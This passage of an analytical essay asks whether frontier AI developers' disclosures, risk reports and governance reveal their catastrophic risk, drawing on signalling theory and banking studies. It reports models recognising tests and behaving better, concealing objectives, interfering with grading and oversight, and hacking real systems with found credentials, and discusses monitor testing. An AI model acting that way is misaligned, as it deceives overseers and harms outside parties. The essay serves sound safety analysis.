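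Research on AI risk factors points to the same weakness. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

These studies concern risks that affect share prices often enough to measure, so none can show whether a warning about human extinction is informative.

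Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complained that listed companies offer only platitudes about AI. They want filings to focus on the commercial pressures that lead companies to deploy AI too early rather than on runaway superintelligence. Anthropic's draft came close to this in one sentence, reported by Wang and Soni, which told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. An outsider who wonders how the company would react to a safety delay can learn more from that sentence than from the warning about extinction.

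### What Anthropic put numbers on

Anthropic's prospectus is precise about some dangers. It describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets in September 2025 and succeeded in a few cases. But thezvi noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

The September draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The company did give figures for its cloud contracts, including $111 billion for Google's and $110 billion for Amazon's. Anthropic must know roughly what it spends on safety, so by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning the omission is a bad sign. A more innocent explanation is that accountants have no agreed definition of safety spending.

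The lack of a probability of catastrophe is easier to excuse. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill humanity within the next decade. A company's lawyers would hesitate to put a number like that in a prospectus because nobody could prove it.

Investors also learned little about how well the safeguards work. Anthropic told them that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quoted a further warning that some capabilities may emerge only after release. These warnings show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they failed in tests. Publishing detailed failure rates might help attackers, but publishing a range or a trend would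 be less risky.

Outside the prospectus, Anthropic did report that safety work used 6% of its research computing in a sample week. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also has figures on AI's role in the company's research and on how the company monitors AI agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gave the week as 13 to 20 July and reported a safety share of about 12% for AI-driven research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. The company also cautioned that computing is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on people than on computers.

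The 6% gives outsiders a baseline for judging effort in later weeks, but it doesn't show how much safety computing Anthropic does. If Anthropic tripled its research computing and cut the safety share to 4%, it would be doing twice as much safety computing as before. Outsiders also have no agreed method for comparing the figure with other developers'.

The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. If Anthropic reclassified one-twentieth of its other research computing as safety work, the share would rise from 6% to 10.7% without any change in what its researchers did.

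Outsiders also can't tell from the monitoring figures how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August and found that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. Even if every blocked action was harmful, the monitor could have stopped nearly all harmful actions if the agents attempted 22,000 of them, or missed about nine in ten if they attempted 200,000.

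### What outsiders can check in a risk report

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, so readers can at least examine the argument step by step. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It deals with misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. A misaligned model is roughly one that does things a reasonable person who fully understood them would object to. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

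thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the argument claim by claim. Other claims concern the pace of research. For instance, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Partly, by testing released models; not for "Model 2", a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally |
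| Severe misalignment that appears across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Mostly not, because much of the evidence comes from training and internal use |
| Anthropic would probably catch harmful behaviour before it caused a catastrophe | No, because the monitoring records are private |
| AI has probably not doubled the speed of its research | No, because outsiders can't see how fast the work would have gone without AI |
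| The total risk is the sum of the risks from known and unknown misalignment | There is nothing to check, because this is true by definition |

The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other claims fail if its models can act covertly after all. thezvi was sceptical that the company would notice harmful behaviour. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

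Anthropic's admissions are more convincing than its reassurances. Besides the missing bioweapon filters, it disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. A careless company could have left these facts out, and outsiders might never have known. thezvi found the report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst problems.

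Reviewers who see unpublished material can test the reassurances too. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey about internal use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

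The review appeared in May, three months after the report. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that neither the report nor the review applied to it. Outsiders can therefore receive a careful check of a claim about one model when a more dangerous one already exists.

Reviewers can also judge what a company cuts from the public version. Anthropic said in another risk report that it removes passages that could help someone misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It shows the full text to an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the cuts are appropriate. METR (2025) judged the cuts in an earlier report justified on balance, and its questions led to revisions that improved the public version.

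Anthropic still decides much of what reviewers see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. If those evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the company's own account of the monitoring records or the 6% figure.

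### Grading the documents

Few investors will read a 186-page risk report, so several groups grade developers for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators, based on public evidence and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

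The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much companies disclose about their models. Companies get one point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as training data or how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so most companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

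These grades mostly measure documents. IBM's 95 is a good score for openness, but IBM doesn't train the most capable models, so the score can't show that it would control them well. SaferAI's earlier ratings show how closely a grade can follow the text. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits in its safety framework with less precise ones. According to itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week. Anthropic's actual safeguards probably hadn't changed much in that week.

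The graders can reasonably reply that looser wording lets a company do less later, so a lower score can be justified before anything else changes. Outsiders also cannot hold a company to a plan it never published. The transparency index describes transparency as a precondition for accountability, which is a more modest claim than that transparent companies are safe. The Future of Life Institute's index also considers models' performance on some safety tests.

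A low grade may therefore be more informative than a high one, because a careless company can hire people to write a good framework, while a careful company has little reason to publish a poor one.

So far, companies with high grades have not avoided serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in December 2025, and in July 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times reported that Google and Meta, which had lower grades, followed with their own disclosures. This is only a rough test of the grades, because companies with more capable models have more opportunities for such incidents, and a company that never searches its records will have none to disclose.

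## When nobody can measure the risk

The argument's fifth premise is that somebody can measure the risk. Board papers, risk reports and grades can only convey what somebody at the developer already knows. If nobody can measure the risk, even an honest developer with a well-informed board could not tell investors and regulators how much danger its models pose.

### Hidden from outsiders or unknown to everyone

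Signalling models such as Spence's are about sellers who know what they are selling, like a car dealer who knows that a gearbox slips and could reveal it but doesn't. A dealer who has never been able to open the gearbox has no such knowledge to reveal, however honest he is.

A frontier developer knows part of its own type, including how much it spends on safety, which tests it skipped and how often managers overruled the safety team. It may not know whether these practices keep the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or at 2%. The developer therefore knows more than outsiders about its effort, but possibly no one knows its level of risk.

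Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is an informed guess that nobody can check against a count of past cases. It also covers AI in general, so it doesn't separate Anthropic's share of the danger from anyone else's.

A developer that doesn't know its risk has to choose its governance based on what it believes that risk to be. Suppose there are 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk developers, and 60% of each group judge their own risk correctly. Those that think they are low-risk accept a committee that can veto releases, because they expect it to block few. The rest refuse. Sixty low-risk developers and 40 high-risk ones then have the veto, so seeing it should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer is low-risk from 50%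 to only 60%, even though no developer has lied. If the developers had known their own risk, the estimate would have risen to 100%.

Overconfidence makes the veto even less informative. If 70% of both low-risk and high-risk developers believe they are low-risk, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the veto is evidence that a developer believes it is safe but not evidence about its actual risk.

### What a clean record is worth

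If nobody can measure the risk directly, outsiders may look at the developer's record instead. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer has a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90.4% chance (0.98⁵). The likelihood ratio is 1.10, so five years without a catastrophe would raise an outsider's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to only 52%.

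| Years without a catastrophe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 120 | 10 | 91% |

A catastrophe, by contrast, is 20 times as likely at the careless developer, so one would cut the outsider's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to about 5%, though by then the estimate would be of little use.

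These figures overstate how much a clean record shows, because they are calculated as if the outsider already knew the two possible rates and only had to choose between them. Without that knowledge, it takes much longer to show that a developer's yearly risk is no higher than 0.1%. If the true yearly risk is p, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer would need about 3,000 clean years to show, with that confidence, that its yearly risk is below 0.1%. Five clean years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 45% at the same confidence.

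Five developers would need 600 years to accumulate 3,000 developer-years, even if they pooled their records. But the calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk and that the outcomes are independent. Developers that train similar models by similar methods may share a blind spot, in which case their five records provide closer to one record's worth of evidence.

The assumption of a constant risk is even less realistic, because developers replace their models every few months. Suppose a developer's annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each year as its models become more capable. The developer has a 97% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the first five years. If it does, it enters the sixth year with a perfect record and a risk of 3.2%, higher than the careless developer's in the example. Better safeguards could also make the risk fall, but a short record wouldn't show that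 either.

Another problem is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to examine the record, so anyone who does examine it will find no such catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from such a record.

### How a fund manager without skill can look skilled

Hedge fund investors face the same problem. A manager can produce good results for years by taking a small chance of ruin. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates this with an invented manager, Oz, who has no skill.

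Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10 percentage points a year. He sells 111 contracts at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within the year. Oz puts the $100 million he raised and the $11 million from the sales into government bills that yield 4%.

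Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, which Oz's investors see as a return of 15.5%. If the event does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves them with about $4.5 million. He charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%, so he can expect more than $19 million in fees over five years. He has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a crash, in which case nobody ever finds out about the risk he took.

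Foster and Young proved that this works for any record. Suppose a manager with a fund worth w wants to multiply it by x in a year, relative to holding a benchmark such as bonds. He sells contracts that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, at a price of 1 − 1/x dollars each. His fund plus the proceeds must cover the full payout, so he can sell c contracts, where c = w + c(1 − 1/x), which gives c = xw. With probability 1/x he owes nothing and keeps xw, and otherwise he has nothing. On average he has w, which is what an unskilled manager should expect.

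An unskilled manager can beat the benchmark by 10% in each of five years with probability 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. Five such years are therefore only 1.6 times as likely from a manager skilled enough to succeed every time. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after a loss doesn't solve the problem unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

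A developer that secretly skips a month of testing resembles Oz, because in most years it releases earlier and suffers no catastrophe. Foster and Young distinguished a con artist, who knows he has no skill, from a manager who wrongly believes he has some, and pointed out that both produce bad outcomes for investors. A developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards resembles the deluded manager.

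The theorem doesn't carry over to AI developers, because it depends on a derivatives market in which Oz can buy exactly the gamble he wants at a fair price. No developer can adjust its chance of catastrophe so precisely. But a careless developer has an easier task than Oz, because it only has to match a record of years without a catastrophe, and it will usually do that without trying.

Transparency carries over only partly as a remedy for frontier AI developers. An auditor who opened Oz's books would find the 111 contracts and could work out their likely cost, although Foster and Young warned that even a detailed audit could miss more complicated schemes. An auditor at a frontier developer might find skipped tests and unmonitored agents, but she would have no market price to help her estimate how much these add to the chance of catastrophe.

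Later research gives more reason for hope about pay. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) proposes long-term contracts that deter managers from taking hidden risks of this kind by moving their pay dates according to their cumulative results. Such contracts work best when losses occur before managers are paid. But even the careless developer with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, so its executives would probably collect bonuses deferred for a decade.

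### Quality that buyers can't judge

A buyer can judge the colour of a shirt before paying for it and the taste of a meal after eating it, but can't judge the quality of some goods by either inspection or experience. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls these credence goods. Car repairs are the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car starts again but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

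Sellers seem to take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's literature survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

Control of catastrophic risk is also a credence good, and inadequate work is harder to detect than in car repair. If a car still won't start, the customer can tell that the mechanic did too little. But an AI developer that does too little to control catastrophic risk will most likely get through the year without a catastrophe, just like one that does enough.

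Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that markets can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that the customer can either verify which treatment the expert provided or hold the expert liable if it was inadequate. Asking a mechanic for the old part is a way to verify the treatment. Liability is weak protection against an AI catastrophe, for the same reason that a guarantee is. Verification is more promising, since an outsider with access could confirm that tests took place and that safeguards were switched on.

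In these models, however, the expert can diagnose the problem. The mechanic knows what the car needs, though he may lie about it. A frontier developer may be more like a mechanic who has replaced a part and still doesn't know whether the brakes will hold. He could show the customer the old part to prove he did the work, but that wouldn't prove the work was sufficient.

Some countries keep doctors and pharmacies separate so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. AI developers are tempted to overlook problems rather than overdiagnose them, because finding a danger means delaying a product. Evaluators who gain nothing from a release wouldn't have that temptation, but they would still have to use the same imperfect tests.

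### Models that recognise a test

Developers test for dangerous behaviour by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does. This works only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be dangerous.

Anthropic called this "a significant limitation" in its September draft, Hindustan Times reported, and went further in some respects in its public prospectus in October. According to Nolan, it warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reported a related admission that AI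 systems, including Anthropic's, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms that grade or oversee models, so a test could produce too favourable a result.

Liability law gives a company reason to include such warnings whether or not they are serious, but researchers have found the same problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models more easily recognised tests in which they acted as agents, the kind that matters most for loss of control.

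A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested for this effect in 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

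Apollo did not go ahead with an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because an early version of the model remarked so often that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Apollo had found no glaring misconduct, but it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A test becomes less informative as dangerous models get better at recognising it. Suppose a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. If dangerous models recognise the test 10% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the estimated probability that a model is safe from 50% to 91%. If they recognise it 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.25 and the estimate rises only to 56%, about the same increase as after ten years without a catastrophe. Running the test again won't help if models recognise it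 from the same clues each time.

Researchers can build tests from records of real work, examine a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods make tests more informative, but they need people and time. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" the corresponding safety measures.

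### What tests and safety cases can establish

A capability test is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was artificial. A failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back.

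Repeated failures are most reassuring when the task is far beyond the model. If the model can't complete the early steps even after researchers have trained it to try, it probably can't complete the whole task. This evidence can support a claim that the risk is low, but it becomes unavailable as models improve.

A near miss shows more convincingly than any theory could that a particular safeguard failed, but by itself it doesn't show how often that safeguard fails. An outsider who hears only that there were three escapes can't tell whether they happened in 100 test runs or 10 million, which would support different conclusions.

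A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a similar form. It draws on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the model's alignment, then claims that the model could not have undermined that assessment. This last claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That support will weaken as models become more reliable, even if Anthropic's tests get no worse.

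An argument written out in this way lets outsiders find its weakest step and notice when a new model invalidates it. But it can't easily support a very low estimate of the risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument implies a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is mistaken can matter more than that probability.

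Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk at 0.1%, with a 95% chance that its reasoning is sound and a risk of 2% if it isn't. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% plus 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, twice the stated figure. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Another test confirming the 0.1% would reduce the total very little unless it also made a mistake in the reasoning less likely.

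### Judging a developer by its smaller failures

A defender of governance signals can still argue that outsiders don't need to measure catastrophic risk directly. Catastrophes usually have precursors, such as smaller incidents, failed safeguards and unauthorised actions, which happen often enough to be counted. A developer whose governance works should have fewer of them and respond to them better, so outsiders can judge it by its record on both.

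Incident counts can distinguish careful developers from careless ones much faster than the absence of catastrophes can. Suppose a careful developer has an average of two serious incidents a year and a careless one has six, and that incidents occur independently at a steady rate. A year with exactly two incidents is then about six times as likely at the careful developer. Seeing such a year would raise an outsider's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 86%, about as much as 94 years without a catastrophe would. Seeing five incidents in a year would instead lower the estimate from 50% to about 18%.

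Incidents at frontier developers are now common enough to count this way. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents disclosed within two months in 2026 by the company, outside researchers or the Australian prime minister.

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. If a careful developer finds and reports both of its incidents, and a careless one finds and reports two of its six, their published records are identical. If the careless developer reports none, it looks like the safer of the two. IBTimes UK noted Anthropic's admission that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misconduct. To compare developers, outsiders would need to know how much activity each one monitored and divide its incidents by the number of agents it ran.

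Even an accurate count of precursor incidents helps outsiders only if it predicts catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one turns into a catastrophe. A developer with ten incidents a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance, has a risk of about 0.1%. A developer with only two, each with a 1-in-100 chance, has a risk of about 2%, which is 20 times as high.

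In some industries engineers can estimate how likely an incident was to lead to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed reactor incidents this way since 1979. When a pump fails, for example, its analysts work out which other components would also have had to fail before the core was damaged, and how likely that was. They call the event a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. They can estimate that chance because they know how a reactor's parts depend on one another and have long records of how often each part fails. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI agent's unauthorised access to a server might lead to mass casualties, and the chance of that will change with each new model.

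| Catastrophe of concern | Possible precursors | Frequent enough to count? | How well they might predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattack | Smaller attacks that use the same methods | Yes | Fairly well, because the main difference is scale |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Escapes from test environments, hidden actions, attempts to disable monitoring | Yes, where developers search for them | Uncertain; a model that conceals its aims might avoid small violations |
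| Biological attack with a model's help | Blocked requests, gaps in filters | Blocked requests are; serious attempts are probably rare | Poorly, because one capable attacker may be enough |

An incident can also warn of a different failure from the one it resembles. According to Mills, one of the four Anthropic models that got into real systems used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet while the instructions indicated that they had no access. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. If Anthropic is right, the incident, though it resembles the start of a loss of control, is strong evidence of a failure to contain and supervise models and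 much weaker evidence that their goals were dangerous. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a working monitor would have had time to intervene.

Developers can also reduce the visible warning signs without reducing the danger. OpenAI and Apollo cut the rate of covert actions by models to about a thirtieth, but some of that drop occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. If regulators rewarded developers for low incident counts, developers would have more reason to train away the behaviour that tests detect and less reason to look for the rest.

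Outsiders can get around part of this problem by judging how a developer responds to incidents. A more capable model may well cause more incidents even at a careful company, but that doesn't excuse staff who take weeks to pass on a warning. It is possible to measure how long a developer takes to discover that a safeguard has failed, then to call a halt, and then to warn the victims. OpenAI's staff first saw its agents' message board in late May 2026, about seven weeks before the company stopped the tests. That delay is good evidence of weak control that summer, however likely the agents were to do something worse.

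A developer can also test its monitors without waiting for real failures, by planting violations in its agents' activity and seeing whether the monitors catch them. If they caught all of 300 planted violations, the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than about 1% of violations like those. A developer could run that many in a week. The main doubt is whether the planted violations resemble what a capable model would do if it were trying to avoid detection. The test also measures control only over kinds of misconduct that someone has already thought of.

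### Signals that survive shared ignorance

A governance structure can still be evidence of effort when nobody knows the level of risk. Outsiders with access can count the safety staff and the planted violations, measure the computing power and the share of agents under monitoring, and check whether a committee has the authority to ask for more of each. But these are all inputs, and two developers with the same inputs may run very different risks.

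Publishing missed violations and gaps in monitoring can also be evidence of a developer's candour, since a less candid developer might withhold them. Before each release, the developer could also publish how many serious incidents it expects in the next six months and how often it expects its safeguards to fail in outside tests. Outsiders could compare these forecasts with the results several times a year. Accurate forecasts about small failures wouldn't prove that the developer is right about catastrophes, but repeated errors would be a good reason to distrust its reassurances.

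A developer's willingness to stop a release is most informative when the evidence about risk is unclear. Suppose a committee reviews 100 proposed releases. Ten are obviously dangerous, 40 pass demanding tests and 50 give inconclusive results. A committee that stops only proven dangers blocks 10 releases, while one that requires good evidence of safety blocks 60. Developers and their directors can adopt the stricter rule without knowing the true risk of any model, because they only have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof.

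The stricter rule also comes closer to the kind of signal Spence described. A developer that had invested in better tests might have only 20 inconclusive results, so the rule would block 30 of its releases, compared with 60 for a developer that had skimped on testing. Outsiders could then reasonably take the rule as a sign that a developer that adopted it had worked hard to understand its models. But the 70 releases that the first developer went ahead with might still share a fault that its tests could not find.

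## Whether governance predicted disasters in banking, cybersecurity and industry

Frontier AI is too new to show whether developers with powerful committees and strict release rules have fewer disasters. Other industries have had such structures for decades and have suffered many failures, so researchers can check whether companies with these structures did better.

Even if companies with a particular governance structure clearly had fewer disasters, the structure may have made them safer, or companies that were already careful may have been more likely to adopt it. An investor who only wants to identify careful companies can use the structure as a signal in either case. But a regulator who wants to make it compulsory needs the first explanation to be true, because a careless company that is forced to adopt the structure may stay careless.

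### Banks before and during the crash of 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit nearly every large bank at once, which makes it a good test of governance that was already in place. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six items in their index concern the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the bank: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives, and how his or her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average, so a bank gets no credit just for having a committee.

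The outcome was tail risk, meaning a bank's average share-price fall on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. Such a bank's shares would fall by an average of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. In 2007 and 2008, the difference in tail risk was 10.6%, and banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

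These differences are modest. In a 2010 version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli also reported that banks with high scores held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis. But by 2012 they had found that this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the disproportionate holdings of the largest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli also examined whether strong risk management caused the lower risk. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade. Their scores also rose no faster, although they should have if banks learn from their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli cite separate research showing that the institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to be fairly stable, much like the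 hidden type in a signalling model, and how it fares in one crisis is evidence of how it will fare in the next.

Tail risk was also lower at the same bank after its score rose, so a stable attitude to risk can't be the whole explanation. But a bank that had become more cautious might have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. The two researchers thought that both explanations mattered in practice and were very difficult to separate.

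The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* raises the possibility that banks would comply but treat the requirements "as nothing more than a nuisance". Even before the law, having a chief risk officer no longer distinguished one bank from another. In the sample of 72 banks, the share with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, the worst year of the crisis.

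### The risk officer's boss

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested some of these features separately in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared the governance of 372 American banks in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Depending on the model, banks with a dedicated risk committee did anywhere from 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better than banks without one, but none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Banks with a chief risk officer in top management lost 38.5% of their value on average, and the others lost 37.9%.

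The researchers also knew whom the chief risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. Banks where the officer reported to the board had significantly better returns than other banks, and those where he reported to the chief executive had significantly worse ones. A likely reason is that the two executives have different goals. The chief executive usually wants the bank to grow, and a risk officer who reports to him may need his permission to warn the directors.

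This result is weak because only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Two or three unusual banks could have produced the difference, so the result is a reason to look at reporting lines but not to rely on them.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had a finance and risk committee. Wood's *An oversight oversight* reported that the committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. The risk committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample met more than five times a year on average. On 29 January 2008, Lehman's committee met on the same day as the full board. The agenda, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2008), allowed two and a half hours for everything, including the committee's report. An assessment that checked only whether Lehman had a risk committee would have rated it highly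 despite how rarely the committee met.

Frequent meetings do not guarantee effective oversight either. The risk committee at the parent of Silicon Valley Bank met 18 times in 2022, but for about eight months of that year the bank had no chief risk officer, the executive who should have kept the committee informed. The bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the directors had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held managers accountable for them.

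### Boards that served shareholders

Other research found that banks with apparently better governance did worse. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, examined large banks in many countries over the same 18 months. They measured governance with a commercial rating from RiskMetrics, which gave high marks to shareholder-friendly boards. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and had been no less risky before it. Stulz (2012) reported that these banks were closer to default in 2006, and argued that there was no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk. A board that presses managers to make shareholders richer will welcome risks that seem likely to do so.

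*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial firms in 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards, or with more of their shares held by large institutions, had worse share returns, apparently for different reasons. Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more institutional ownership had taken more risk before the crisis, while firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during it, which protected lenders at shareholders' expense.

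An independent board could therefore look bad in a study of share prices because it had made its bank safer for lenders. Similarly, if an AI developer's directors delayed a profitable model, the delay might count as bad governance in a study that measured success by share price, even though a regulator might strongly approve of it.

The findings on bank boards also conflict. Aebi and colleagues describe research by Cornett and others on about 300 American banks, in which banks with more independent boards did better in the crisis. They also describe research by Minton and others, in which banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk and then did worse. Yet Ellul and Yerramilli's index counts a director's financial experience as a strength. Perhaps an expert can see a risk more clearly and still decide to take it.

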